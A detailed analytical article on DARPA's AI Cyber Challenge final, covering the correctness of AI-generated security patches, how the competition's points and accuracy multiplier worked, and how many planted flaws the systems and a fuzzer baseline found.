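Changed functionality may be the hardest kind of patch error for a team to notice, because nothing crashes and the program appears to work. An archive tool that converts relative links to absolute ones still unpacks files, but the links can break when somebody moves the folder. In libavif, an image library, a patch produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures because the colour conversion depends on neighbouring pixels. One of the new bugs was just as hard to notice, an extra `break` statement in shadowsocks-libev that made part of the encoding logic unreachable. The functional tests did not detect it.

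Some rejections are clearer than others. A limit on repetitions leaves the faulty loop in the code, but it stops an attacker from keeping the program busy forever, and some maintainers might accept it as a stopgap. The reviewers were stricter and required a patch to fix the underlying defect. Another pair of reviewers might have rejected a somewhat different number of patches. Errors such as the unreachable encoding logic leave much less room for disagreement.

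It is also uncertain how many of the 46 rejected results would have survived the final. Replaying every team's PoVs might have exposed some of the incomplete fixes, since the patched program can still crash on a different input. It would not have caught the altered links or the wrong colours, which cause no crash.

Between them, the two agents correctly repaired 36 flaws, mostly easier ones. Zhang and colleagues describe the 36 as basic cases in which the sanitizer's report pointed directly to the cause and the nearby code was enough to work out a fix. Typical repairs added a missing bounds check or corrected a single line. The agents did worse when the crash occurred far from the mistake that caused it, which is also when a patch can most easily treat the symptom instead of the mistake.

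*SoK: Towards Effective Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2025) cites earlier research in which about 12 per cent of human-written security patches were defective. Seven per cent did not fully fix the flaw and 5 per cent introduced a new one. The AI agents' error rates were three to four times as high, but this comparison is rough because the two reviews probably used different standards. Claude 3.7 Sonnet is also an old model, and current models may make far fewer of these errors. A lower error rate would make a pass more trustworthy, but the checks would be no better at catching the remaining errors.

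### The finalists' accuracy rates are on a different scale

Zhang and colleagues also report how many of each finalist's patches counted as accurate in the competition.

| Team | Patches counted | Share accurate |
|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 37 | 83.8% |
| Trail of Bits | 24 | 79.2% |
| Theori | 63 | 31.7% |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 60 | 23.3% |
| Shellphish | 11 | 100% |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 4 | 75.0% |
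| Lacrosse | 3 | 33.3% |

Team Atlanta's 83.8 per cent and Claude Code's 62 per cent (33 of 53) measure different things. The first is the competition's accuracy rate, the share of submissions that the automatic scoring accepted. The second is the share of patches judged correct in a manual review after they had already passed the automatic checks. Team Atlanta's winning system may have written better patches, but comparing these two figures can't show that.

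The accuracy rate can be far below or far above the share of patches that a careful reviewer would approve. If a CRS submits three perfect patches for the same flaw, the selection process picks one and counts the other two as inaccurate, so the rate is 33 per cent. A CRS that submits a single patch that caps a loop without repairing it has a rate of 100 per cent if the patch passes the four steps. The rate also leaves out patches that failed only the functional tests, because DARPA treated those as neutral.

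The two lowest rates among the teams with many patches seem to be largely due to repeated patches and deliberate risk-taking. Zhang and colleagues found that the inaccurate patches from Theori and all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain came in bursts on one or two challenges. They suspect, among other causes, that the systems generated patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. (According to a note to their table, the counts exclude duplicates, but this probably refers to PoVs, since the rules counted redundant patches as inaccurate.) Theori also took risks deliberately. Trail of Bits, relying on an interview with Theori, wrote that the team would submit up to two speculative patches for every patch it had confirmed with a PoV.

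The two scales have already been mixed up. *PatchBench* (2026), a benchmark for AI repair agents, cites a study as showing that 16 to 38 per cent of the patches from Team Atlanta and Claude Code passed all automatic checks but were semantically incorrect. The 38 per cent matches the manual review of Claude Code. The 16 per cent appears to be 100 minus Team Atlanta's 83.8 per cent, which gives the share of patches that were not accepted in the competition's scoring. Semantically incorrect patches pass the automatic checks, so they would normally have been counted among the accurate or redundant patches instead.

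Zhang and colleagues write that the finalists also produced semantically incorrect patches, though mostly at lower rates than the two agents. This claim is easy to misread because they support it with the competition's accuracy rates and give no rejection rate from a manual review of the finalists' patches.

Their comparison of what each side could repair has a similar problem. They credit the finalists with repairing 16 flaws that neither agent repaired correctly. The agents together repaired 36, of which the finalists missed nine and repaired the other 27. That gives the finalists a total of 43, the same as the number of patched flaws that DARPA announced. The finalists' total therefore seems to include every flaw whose patch passed the scoring, while the agents' total includes only those whose patches also satisfied the reviewers. By the automatic standard alone, Claude Code's patches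 passed for 53 flaws and MultiRetrieval's for 57, each more than all the finalists together, although the agents had the advantage of starting with the PoVs.

The finalists' patches were not necessarily bad. Zhang and colleagues name several cases, such as the double free in systemd, in which a finalist found the correct fix and an agent did not. It is not known how many of the 43 would pass the review that rejected more than a third of Claude Code's results.

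### What the finalists did about it

The finalists knew that a patch could pass and still be wrong, and most tested more than the rules required. Their methods addressed different kinds of error.

Testing a patch against several PoVs is meant to catch incomplete fixes. Team Atlanta's CRS used one PoV while writing a patch, to keep each attempt fast, then replayed all its PoVs before submitting the patch. Buttercup, the Trail of Bits system, used up to 15 PoVs per sanitizer throughout. A CRS could test only against the PoVs it had found, but the organizers tested patches against PoVs pooled from all the teams.

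Fuzzing the patched program can find inputs that nobody has submitted, including ones that trigger crashes the patch introduced. Shellphish's CRS did this for five minutes per patch. FuzzingBrain fuzzed for 25 seconds, and only when it had written a patch without a PoV. Both times are short. A fuzzer also reports only crashes, so the patch that changed relative links would pass no matter how long the fuzzer ran.

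Three systems used a language model to review patches. Team Atlanta's model judged whether a patch addressed the root cause and followed the prescribed repair strategy. Shellphish's and FuzzingBrain's models assessed whether a fix was superficial, easy to bypass or likely to have side effects. In principle, a model can detect all five kinds of error, including those that never cause a crash. But its verdict is a judgment about the code, and that judgment may be wrong for the same reasons as the patch, particularly if the same model produced both.

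Shellphish combined all three methods and had no inaccurate patches. Zhang and colleagues credit this partly to its strict filtering, but also point to the particular challenges it patched. Eleven patches are too few to conclude much more, because a system whose patches each had an 85 per cent chance of acceptance would have all 11 accepted about one time in six.

Zhang and colleagues observe that the more accurate systems tended to use several PoVs, fuzzing or some form of reflection by a language model. Yet FuzzingBrain used all three to some extent and was the least accurate. The competition had seven teams, which differed in many other ways, so its results can't show how much each method contributed.

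### Tests that go beyond the original crash

Research on vulnerability repair has since tested patches more aggressively. *P2Patch* (2026) tested patches for 101 publicly catalogued flaws in C, C++ and Java software. After a patch passed initial validation, an attacking component searched for another way to trigger the same vulnerability, and it found one in 41 per cent of runs. The next patch also had to stop each confirmed bypass.

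The study then judged the final patches with security checks that the repair process had not used. The method scored 0.847 on one measure and 0.625 on another, compared with 0.781 and 0.421 for a single repair attempt. The improved score on the second measure is still more than a third below the maximum. *P2Patch* describes the method as bounded testing and does not claim to prove that a patch is complete.

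The competition's pooled PoVs were a weaker form of the same idea, because they came from systems looking for flaws in the original code, whereas the attacker in *P2Patch* targets one specific patch. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a future competition could let systems attack each other's patches.

Running more attacks would not detect changed functionality, and researchers have tried two ways of testing for it. One uses the tests that developers write when they fix a flaw. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) extracts these tests from the projects' own fixes and explains how they differ from the other checks. Replaying a PoV shows whether the known input still crashes the program, and older tests show whether existing features still work. The developer's new test shows whether the patched code behaves as intended on inputs close to the bug. In the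 hospital example, this would be the test with two long names.

Most of the planted flaws in AIxCC were new, so no maintainer had fixed them or written such a test. The organizers could write their own tests, and some of the hidden tests may have served this purpose. The patches that the reviewers rejected suggest that the tests were not thorough enough.

The other way needs no new tests. *DeepDiff* (2026) compares a patched program with the original, flawed version on inputs that do not trigger the vulnerability. The original presumably handled those inputs correctly, so any difference is a warning sign. In one of its examples, the comparison exposed an incorrect patch that had built successfully, passed the developers' tests and stopped the crash. The same method should detect the changed links in Commons Compress, because an ordinary archive would unpack differently before and after the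 patch. It would not detect the shortened names in the hospital example, because every name long enough to be cut also crashed the original program, leaving no correct behaviour to compare with.

Some benchmarks have adopted stricter tests of this sort. AutoPatchBench, which Meta (2025) released for AI systems that repair crashes found by fuzzing, checks patches with further fuzzing and with differential testing, which compares how two versions of a program behave. *PatchBench* addresses a different problem, which is that a model may have memorized the historical fix. It moves old vulnerabilities into newer versions of the software and alters the code around them, so that a patch copied from memory would no longer fit.

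Other work still relies on the original crash to judge patches. *The History Is the Detector* (2026) reports a prototype that wrote patches for 23 findings. For each patch, the PoV had to crash the original program, fail to crash the patched program, and crash the program again once the patch was removed. All 23 patches passed. The last condition helps show that the patch stopped the crash, but it does not test other inputs, and the paper states that the result does not measure whether the patches are correct in general. Manual reviewers could still reject many patches from a set that all passed this check.

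A patch can pass and look like a security improvement without fixing the vulnerability. 1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* describes fixes that swap a dangerous component for a restricted version of it, which may block the malicious text in the PoV while other inputs can still reach the weakness. When 1Password asked the AI companies whose models it had studied for advice, Anthropic replied that patch generation has outpaced verification. Anthropic recommended checking patches by running code rather than inspecting it, with human experts as the final reviewers for now.

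*Root-Cause-Driven Automated Vulnerability Repair* (2026) describes expert review as usually reliable but too laborious for the number of vulnerabilities awaiting a fix. AIxCC's final had 202 counted patches from seven systems, few enough for a small group of experts to read in a few weeks. A system that writes patches for thousands of projects would produce far more, and whoever runs it would have to decide which ones a person reads.

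## How the checks were turned into points

The checks on PoVs and patches gave yes-or-no answers. To rank seven teams, DARPA had to decide how much each answer was worth and what a wrong submission should cost. A team's total was the sum of its scores on the individual challenges, and DARPA's guide to the final gives this formula for each one:

challenge score = AM × (PoV points + patch points + SARIF points + bundle points)

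AM is the accuracy multiplier, a number between 0 and 1 that falls as the share of wrong submissions rises. SARIF is the standard format of the static-analysis alerts that a CRS could label correct or incorrect. A bundle is a submission that groups two or three items (a PoV, a patch or a SARIF report) about the same flaw.

### What each submission was worth

| Submission | Submitted at once | Submitted at the deadline |
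|---|---|---|
| PoV | 2 | 1 |
| Patch | 6 | 3 |
| SARIF assessment | 1 | 0.5 |

According to Zhang and colleagues, the weights reflect how much work each item saves a developer. A patch fixes a vulnerability, while a PoV only proves that it exists and a SARIF assessment classifies an existing alert. The weights therefore don't measure difficulty, so a team with twice as many points had not necessarily solved problems that were twice as hard.

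The values fell steadily over the course of a challenge. DARPA multiplied each one by

0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)

which is 1 at the start and 0.5 at the deadline. For a SARIF assessment, the clock started when the organizers sent the alert.

If a CRS submitted several PoVs for one flaw, only the last one scored. An extra PoV did not reduce accuracy, but it lowered the score because it replaced an earlier submission that was worth more.

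### Bundles

A correct bundle of a PoV and a patch earned half their combined value. Including the matching SARIF report added 3 points. Bundling a SARIF report with only a PoV earned 1 point, and bundling it with only a patch earned 2.

If any pairing was wrong, the bundle's value became negative. Zhang and colleagues give the possible range as −7 to 7, but DARPA's formula, read literally, sets the SARIF bonus to zero when a pairing is wrong, so the largest loss would be 4.

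Bundles made proving and repairing a flaw worth much more than doing either alone. At full value, a patch by itself earned 6 points, while a PoV, a patch and a bundle of the two earned 12. Most bundles needed little extra reasoning, because a CRS that had written a patch in response to a PoV already had the information needed to pair them. Of the 99 bundles in the final, 85 were simple pairs of this kind. Ninety-one of the 99 were correct. In seven of the eight failures, the patch did not work, so it was worth nothing and the loss from pairing it with a PoV was at most 1 point.

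DARPA counted at most one bundle per patch, so the scoring favored narrow patches even more. Suppose a CRS immediately finds all five overflows in shadowsocks-libev. If it submits one patch that fixes them all, it earns 10 points for the PoVs, 6 for the patch and 4 for a bundle, or 20 in total. If it submits five narrow patches, it earns 60.

Across all seven teams, patches accounted for about 42 per cent of the points, PoVs 29 per cent, bundles 26 per cent and SARIF assessments 3 per cent.

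### A worked example

A CRS working on a 12-hour challenge submits a valid PoV after three hours and a patch that fixes the same flaw after six, then bundles them.

| Submission | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| PoV after 3 hours | 2 × (0.5 + 9/24) | 1.75 |
| Patch after 6 hours | 6 × (0.5 + 6/24) | 4.5 |
| Bundle | 0.5 × (1.75 + 4.5) | 3.125 |
| Total | | 9.375 |

All three submissions are accurate, so the multiplier is 1 and the CRS keeps all 9.375 points.

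Now suppose the patch is valid but fixes a different flaw from the one the PoV triggers. The PoV and the patch still score, but the bundle subtracts 3.125 points, which leaves 3.125 points before a small accuracy penalty.

### The accuracy multiplier

DARPA calculated the multiplier separately for each challenge:

AM = 1 − (1 − r)⁴

Here r is the number of accurate submissions divided by the number of accurate and inaccurate ones together. Some submissions counted as neither.

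| | Accurate | Inaccurate | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoV | The one that scores for each flaw | Causes no reproducible crash | Duplicates an earlier valid PoV |
| Patch | Selected for scoring | Fails to apply or build, fixes no known flaw, or is not selected | Builds but fails a functional test |
| SARIF assessment | The last one, if correct | Wrong, or replaced by a later one | None |
| Bundle | Correct and not a duplicate | Wrong or a duplicate | None |

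Malformed messages and errors on the organizers' server were also neutral.

If the CRS in the example also submits three patches that fix nothing, it has three accurate and three inaccurate submissions, so r is 0.5. The multiplier is then 0.9375, and the score falls from 9.375 to 8.79. With twelve such patches instead of three, r is 0.2, the multiplier is 0.5904 and the score is 5.54.

Some published accounts of the scoring contain mistakes. *All You Need Is A Fuzzing Brain* (2025), the paper on the fourth-placed system, prints the multiplier as 1 − (1 − r)/4, which would deduct at most a quarter of the points. lkmidas values a patch at 5 points instead of 6.

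### The price of a guess

If wrong answers carried no penalty, a CRS could submit thousands of patches and let the organizers' automatic oracle find the good ones. The score would then depend partly on how many guesses a team could submit. The oracle can reject bad patches without human effort, but a maintainer has to spend time on each one. According to DARPA's guide, the multiplier was meant to represent accuracy and to cancel out what a CRS might gain from wrong submissions, "disincentivizing any brute-force or oracle approaches".

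The multiplier penalized flooding heavily. If a CRS submits 100 patches just before the deadline and only one is right, it gets about 0.12 points instead of 3. But the fourth power keeps the penalty very small until most submissions are wrong.

| Accurate share of submissions | Points lost |
|---|---|
| 90% | 0.01% |
| 70% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 6.25% |
| 40% | 13% |
| 20% | 41% |
| 10% | 66% |

A CRS that made one bad submission for every good one would lose only about a sixteenth of its points, though a project receiving those submissions would probably find the tool tiresome. Zhang and colleagues describe the curve as a balance between letting teams explore techniques and keeping the systems practical. A mild penalty also makes sense because the count of inaccurate submissions included redundant patches, some of which were good repairs, and a harsher multiplier would have penalized those too.

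A CRS could therefore raise its expected score by guessing in moderation. Suppose that the CRS in the example has made no mistakes and, just before the deadline, has an untested patch for a second flaw. A correct patch would add 3 points and a wrong one would subtract only 0.04, so submitting it raises the expected score if it has more than about a 1 per cent chance of being right. After three wrong patches, the break-even chance rises to about 12 per cent, but after twelve it falls to about 8 per cent because the CRS has fewer points left to lose. A CRS that had scored nothing on a challenge risked nothing by guessing, unless it later scored on that challenge.

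DARPA acknowledged that it could not rule out loopholes in the scoring. It declared that exploiting the algorithm without addressing vulnerabilities was against the spirit of the competition, but teams could still submit genuine repair attempts that were unlikely to succeed.

DARPA deliberately exempted patches that failed functional tests from the penalty. It argued that developers normally revise a patch after a failed test, and that a CRS might have no way to run the tests itself. In that case, a penalty would have punished the CRS for lacking information.

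This exception left one oracle that a CRS could use without penalty. A CRS could not read the hidden tests, but it could keep adjusting a patch until they passed. A patch that passed the tests but fixed nothing still counted as inaccurate, so retrying mainly helped a CRS avoid breaking functionality that the tests covered.

### How teams responded

The finalists disagreed about how much risk to take, mainly with patches for flaws they could not prove. Team Atlanta's CRS could write such patches, but after much debate and after trials on its own benchmark, the team decided not to submit them. Theori, all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain and Lacrosse allowed them.

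All three limited the risk by waiting, but they lost points to time decay. Theori's system held such patches for at least 45 minutes and also took into account how well its PoV-based patches had done. FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had passed, when a patch was worth 4.5 points. Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline, when a patch was worth little more than 3 points.

Shellphish's system delayed patches for a different reason. It waited at least an hour to choose a smaller set of patches covering all the PoVs it had found. In a 12-hour challenge, an hour's delay lowered a patch's score by only 0.25 points.

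### Second and third place

The multiplier barely changed most teams' scores, but it swapped second and third place. The scores before penalties in this table come from adding each team's penalty back to its final score, using the figures Zhang and colleagues report.

| Team | Before penalties | Penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 393.2 | −0.4 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 220.0 | −0.6 | 219.4 |
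| Theori | 227.0 | −16.3 | 210.7 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 167.2 | −13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 136.0 | −0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 105.3 | −0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 10.7 | −1.1 | 9.6 |

Theori led Trail of Bits by 7.0 points before penalties but finished 8.7 points behind. The difference in prize money was $1.5 million. The day after the results, before DARPA had released the data, Trail of Bits (2025) wrote that it believed accuracy had been a determining factor in its second-place finish.

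Theori's penalty was large because its accuracy was low enough to reach the steep part of the multiplier curve. Zhang and colleagues counted 43 of its 63 patches and 21 of its 55 PoVs as inaccurate. Team Atlanta put Theori's overall accuracy at 44.4 per cent and calculated a multiplier of about 0.904, which would have reduced its score by nearly 10 per cent. The actual loss was 7.2 per cent, because DARPA applied the multiplier to each challenge separately, so errors concentrated in one challenge did not reduce the points from the others.

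The scores don't clearly support the conclusion that Theori lost second place by submitting patches without PoVs. Team Atlanta reports that three of these patches were correct. Each was worth at least 3 points before penalties, so together they contributed at least 9 of Theori's 227.0 points before penalties. Without them, Theori would have had at most 218.0 points, less than Trail of Bits' 219.4, even if every penalty had been removed. This estimate relies on Team Atlanta's early count and assumes that Theori would not have repaired those flaws in some other way. If the estimate is right, Theori needed to keep the correct patches and avoid about half of the penalty to finish second, for instance by removing more duplicate patches and rechecking its PoVs.

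The gap between the two teams was also only 8.7 points, less than the 9.375 that the PoV, patch and bundle earned for a single flaw in the worked example. Both systems stopped gaining many points partway through the round, probably because of technical failures, so their order is weak evidence about which was better at finding or repairing flaws.

The scoring rules could affect a team without reducing its multiplier. According to lkmidas, the final rulings on duplicates and accuracy came after the third exhibition round, and 42-b3yond-6ug responded by building two new components to filter out duplicate patches. The team finished them very close to the deadline, with little time for testing. In the scored round it earned 70.1 points for PoVs, second only to Team Atlanta's 79.6, but just 14.2 for patches. Zhang and colleagues attribute most of the shortfall to a bug in how its system submitted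 patches. The team lost far more points to this bug than the 0.3 it lost to the multiplier, but neither lkmidas nor Zhang and colleagues say whether the bug was in the new components.

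## What the systems found and fixed among the planted flaws

The seven finalists together found 54 of the 63 planted flaws, or 86 per cent, and patched 43, which is 68 per cent of all the planted flaws and 80 per cent of those found. A flaw counts as found if at least one CRS submitted a valid PoV for it. It counts as patched if at least one patch passed the scoring, whether or not an expert reviewer would have approved it.

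### Seventy flaws or sixty-three

DARPA first announced lower percentages. On stage at DEF CON, in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge* (2025), the program manager, Andrew Carney, reported that the systems had found 77 per cent of the planted flaws and patched 61 per cent. He used the same counts, 54 found and 43 patched, but divided them by 70. DARPA later added an editor's note to its news release, saying that a review had put the number of planted flaws at 63. This correction raised the share found by almost nine percentage points.

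CyberScoop's *DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery* (2025) still gives the old figures of 77 and 61 per cent. A page by the ACTION AI Institute, whose research Shellphish drew on for its CRS, also gives the 77 per cent figure.

The corrected release contains a smaller mistake. It gives 68 per cent as the share patched "of the vulnerabilities identified", but that is the share of all 63 planted vulnerabilities. The systems patched 80 per cent of those they identified.

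All these totals combine the results of seven systems, and no single system came close to 54. Team Atlanta's CRS had valid PoVs for 43 different flaws, some of them zero-days, so it found at most 68 per cent of the planted ones. Trail of Bits, in second place, reported 28 flaws found and 19 patches. A software project that adopted one of these systems would get only that system's results.

The average cost also depends on what is counted. According to Carney, the seven systems spent about $359,000, or roughly $6,600 per planted flaw found, although that money also paid for everything else they did. DARPA's figure is about $152 per successful task, where a task can be a PoV, a patch, a SARIF assessment or a bundle. At that rate, $359,000 would cover about 2,360 successful tasks, but Zhang and colleagues count only 590 submissions, correct and incorrect, excluding duplicates. DARPA presumably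 either included duplicates or left out part of the spending.

### How the organizers built the challenges

The organizers picked open-source projects that matter to critical infrastructure or health care, and added some of them to OSS-Fuzz. They then wrote flaws into the code. Most of the 63 flaws were new, though a few were genuine ones discovered while the organizers were preparing the challenges. The flaws cover 34 types of weakness. More than half of the flaws (34) are in four projects: Wireshark, PDFBox, curl and POI (a Java library for Microsoft Office files).

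The organizers had their own PoV for every planted flaw, so all 63 could be reached through a harness and could cause a crash. The 86 per cent is the share of these flaws for which at least one of seven systems produced its own crashing input. It isn't a detection rate for software flaws in general, which nobody can calculate from the competition's data.

The planted flaws also varied in difficulty, partly by design. The organizers intended the flaws in Wireshark, systemd and shadowsocks-libev to test patching and deduplication more than discovery. Those three projects account for 21 of the 63 planted flaws.

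Daniel Stenberg, curl's lead developer, looked up what the organizers had done to curl and described it in *AIxCC curl details* (2025). They had added six flaws:

- Three are in handlers for invented network protocols, one of them called "totallyfineprotocl". Each makes the program write to address zero, which crashes it.
- One copies a web server's `X-Powered-by` header into a 64-byte buffer without checking its length.
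- One passes text from outside to a function that treats it as formatting instructions.
- One looks up the current second in a table with entries for 0 to 59, so a leap second, numbered 60, reads past the end.

Stenberg considered the flaws planted in his project "rather straight forward". He suspected that many current tools would catch them and thought future competitions should be harder. He had not looked closely at the other projects and acknowledged that their flaws might be harder.

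A few flaws resembled puzzles more than mistakes. Zhang and colleagues mention three backdoors, in curl, systemd and Commons Compress, labelled with the word "flag", as in capture-the-flag hacking contests. Fixing them only required deleting the added code.

*A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), which used the Java flaws from the delta-scan challenges, describes them as intentionally non-trivial, often spread over several files and impossible to fix without understanding how the project is organized. This differs from the previous description but doesn't contradict it, since that one concerns finding flaws in a C project and this one concerns fixing flaws in Java. Zhang and colleagues take a middle view, that the whole set rewarded coping with the variety of real software more than solving exceptionally difficult problems.

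Delta-scan challenges gave a CRS a further advantage. The code changes that contained planted flaws were fairly small, between 163 and 1,407 lines, while those without one ranged from 3,200 lines to more than a million. Most changes a maintainer receives contain no vulnerability, so the systems' success on small changes with a planted flaw may not carry over to scanning every incoming change.

### The rise since the semifinal

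DARPA cites the improvement between the two rounds as evidence that the technology advanced significantly.

| | Semifinal, 2024 | Final, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Planted flaws | 59 | 63 |
| Found | 22 (37%) | 54 (86%) |
| Patched | 15 (25%) | 43 (68%) |
| Patched, as a share of those found | 68% | 80% |
| Average time to patch | 2 hours | 45 minutes |
| Systems whose results DARPA pooled | Nearly 40 | 7 |
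| Projects | 5, including the Linux kernel | 24, without the kernel |
| Time per challenge | About 4 hours | 6 or 12 hours |

The fourth row shows why the press release's wording matters. If the final's 68 per cent were a share of the flaws found, patching would not have improved since the semifinal.

The systems almost certainly improved between the semifinal and the final, but the table can't show by how much because nearly everything else changed too. lkmidas reports that only one team found a flaw in the Linux kernel during the semifinal, and DARPA dropped the kernel for the final. Budgets were also hundreds of times larger in the final, and the time limits were longer.

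DARPA also relaxed the rules for the final. A CRS no longer had to name the sanitizer and the code change behind a crash, or find a flaw before patching it. Every project now used the OSS-Fuzz format for builds, whereas each semifinal project had needed its own preparation. The teams also had three exhibition rounds to find bugs in their own systems, while the semifinal had been a single run.

The language models were also different. Carney's list of the finalists' most-used models includes Claude Opus 4, o3 and GPT-4.1, none of which existed in August 2024. Part of the rise therefore comes from progress in the AI companies' models rather than in the teams' CRS designs.

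The number of systems, however, favors the semifinal. DARPA pooled results from nearly 40 systems in that round and only seven in the final, and more systems should find more flaws between them. A clean comparison would mean running the 2025 systems on the 2024 challenges under the 2024 rules and budgets, once with the old models and once with the new ones.

### What a fuzzer found without a language model

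Comparing the finalists with a conventional tool on the same flaws avoids most of these problems. Zhang and colleagues ran a fuzzer with no language model on every harness that contained a planted flaw. Each harness got 16 processor cores for six hours, or until the fuzzer had found all its planted flaws. They ran the experiment three times, using 8,906 processor-hours in total, and counted a flaw as found if any run found it.

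| | Planted flaws | Found by the fuzzer | Missed by the fuzzer, found by a finalist | Missed by both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | 40 | 30 (75%) | 8 | 2 |
| Java | 23 | 4 (17%) | 14 | 5 |
| Total | 63 | 34 (54%) | 22 | 7 |

The 54 flaws that the finalists found consist of these 22 and 32 of the 34 that the fuzzer found. Fuzzing, a technique older than language models, could therefore find about three-fifths of the flaws they discovered.

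The gap between the languages has several causes. Java programs in the competition often expected structured input, such as XML, which random changes tend to break. Many of the Java flaws caused timeouts or exhausted memory, which fuzzers handle badly. The starting inputs from OSS-Fuzz were also poorer for Java.

The table implies that the finalists found a larger share of the planted flaws in C than in Java, although DARPA wrote that their success rates in the two languages were similar. The finalists missed two flaws that the fuzzer found, but whichever two those were, they found at least 90 per cent in C and at most 78 per cent in Java. The gap between the languages was much smaller than the fuzzer's, and most of the flaws that the finalists found and the fuzzer missed were in Java.

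Zhang and colleagues gave the fuzzer an important advantage by pointing it at the right harnesses, while a CRS had to divide its effort among all the harnesses, of which the projects had 301 in total. The fuzzer also ran in a laboratory, where no other challenges competed for the same machines. But it had at most six hours, even for challenges that gave a CRS twelve, and it lacked the example inputs that some teams had collected beforehand. Zhang and colleagues warn that a longer run or a different fuzzer might find more, and they present the 34 as an estimate of what a typical setup should have solved, not as the limit of fuzzing.

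The authorship matters because no outside group has repeated the experiment. The authors came from Team Atlanta, all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain, Lacrosse and the organizer Kudu Dynamics. The fuzzer came from Team Atlanta's CRS, and a gift from the team helped fund the research. A stronger baseline makes the finalists' achievement look smaller, so the experiment doesn't look like an attempt to flatter them.

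### What language models added

Six of the seven systems each found 7 to 16 flaws that the fuzzer had missed. Zhang and colleagues attribute this largely to language models. Trail of Bits, Theori and all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain relied on fairly basic fuzzing plus language models, and all three found several such flaws. Fewer teams used other improvements to fuzzing.

Part of the advantage came from knowing which code had changed. Of the 22 extra flaws, 15 were in delta-scan challenges, where a language model could read the code change, identify a likely flaw and write an input to trigger it. Conventional tools can also use a code change, through directed fuzzing, which concentrates on inputs that come closer to a chosen piece of code. Team Atlanta and 42-b3yond-6ug both used directed fuzzing, but neither found a delta-scan flaw that every system without it had missed.

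Some flaws were hard for the fuzzer to trigger because of the input's format. In curl, one of them could be reached only with a sequence of records, each consisting of a type, a length and a value. If a fuzzer inserts a byte into one record without updating its length, the program mistakes where the next record starts and misreads the rest of the input. A language model can work out the format from the code that parses the records, and typically writes a short Python script that builds the input with the correct lengths.

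Other flaws lay behind an encoding. One in Commons Compress involved URL encoding, in which `%2e` stands for a full stop and `%2f` for a slash. In simplified form, it works as follows:

1. An archive contains a file named `%2e%2e%2fsettings`.
2. The program checks the name for `../`, which would lead out of the destination folder. It finds nothing.
3. The program decodes the name, which becomes `../settings`.
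4. It writes the file one folder above the one the user chose.

The repair is to decode the name before checking it. A fuzzer has little to guide it towards the encoded name. In the earlier `FUZ` example, each correct letter opened a new part of the code, which showed that the fuzzer was getting closer. Here, the program treats a name with half of the sequence right like any other file name. A language model can read the code, identify that the check comes too early, and write the encoded name directly. Other planted flaws required the same kind of reasoning about compressed data, Unicode characters or arithmetic conditions.

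It remains uncertain how much of the improvement is due to language models. Zhang and colleagues did not test this directly by running the finalists' systems with the models switched off. Some systems also used far more computing time than the fuzzer, so they may have found a few of the 22 by fuzzing for longer.

The spending figures suggest that a system could prove many flaws with little use of language models. 42-b3yond-6ug spent $1,100 on language models and proved 41 flaws, including zero-days. Trail of Bits spent $21,100 and proved 28, although its system largely stopped producing results partway through the round.

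### The flaws that nobody found

Nine planted flaws were missed by all seven finalists. The fuzzer found two of them, but neither it nor the finalists could trigger a crash from the other seven.

The two in C were in curl. One required the input to pass through a series of bit operations, and the other required encryption with AES, a standard cipher, combined with Base64, a way of writing binary data as text. A model had to work backwards through several steps to find input bytes that would produce the required result, and a mistake at any step made the bytes wrong. Zhang and colleagues suggest letting the model check such calculations with tools.

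These two appear to be among the invented protocol handlers that Stenberg considered crude, judging by how the flaws are distributed over the curl challenges in both accounts. If so, the disagreement about their difficulty arises because a reader who sees the faulty line recognizes the mistake immediately, while a PoV also has to get through the decryption that precedes it. AIxCC's discovery score measured the ability to produce a working PoV, so the 86 per cent may understate how many of the planted flaws the systems could have pointed out, while overstating how they would do on flaws that no harness can reach.

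The five in Java seem to belong to the PDFBox harness with the timeouts and memory exhaustion described earlier, where one easily triggered timeout repeatedly kept the fuzzers from reaching other flaws. A better language model would not have fixed this weakness in the fuzzing process unless somebody had also changed how the systems handled repeated timeouts.

### Why the ranking partly measured reliability

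The number of flaws a team proved doesn't closely match its rank. The counts in this table are calculated from the submission totals and accuracy rates that Zhang and colleagues report. They include zero-days, and one accepted patch could repair several flaws. The points already include the accuracy penalty. The rest of each final score comes from bundles and SARIF assessments.

| Team | Flaws proved | Patches accepted | PoV points | Patch points | Final score |
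|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 43 | 31 | 79.6 | 171.0 | 392.8 |
| Trail of Bits | 28 | 19 | 52.4 | 100.9 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 34 | 20 | 54.3 | 101.6 | 210.7 |
| all_you_need_is_a_fuzzing_brain | 28 | 14 | 52.3 | 68.8 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 28 | 11 | 47.8 | 54.3 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 41 | 3 | 70.1 | 14.2 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 4.9 | 9.6 |

42-b3yond-6ug proved 41 flaws, almost as many as the winner, but finished sixth, mainly because of a bug in its patch submission. It had only three patches accepted, so it missed most of the points for patches and bundles.

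The organizers released the challenges in seven phases. Trail of Bits' system was competitive until the third phase and Theori's until the fourth, after which both gained little. Zhang and colleagues hypothesize that the most likely trigger was Wireshark, which arrived in the third phase. Its 47 harnesses took up about 20.9 gigabytes each once built, close to a terabyte in all, so a system that didn't manage its disk space carefully could fill the disk and crash. The researchers also suggest that Theori's system may have failed to clean up after finished challenges, since it was still working on first-phase projects during the third phase, according to its records. Lacrosse's system stopped for good when the machine that assigned its tasks ran out of memory, according to the team's own review.

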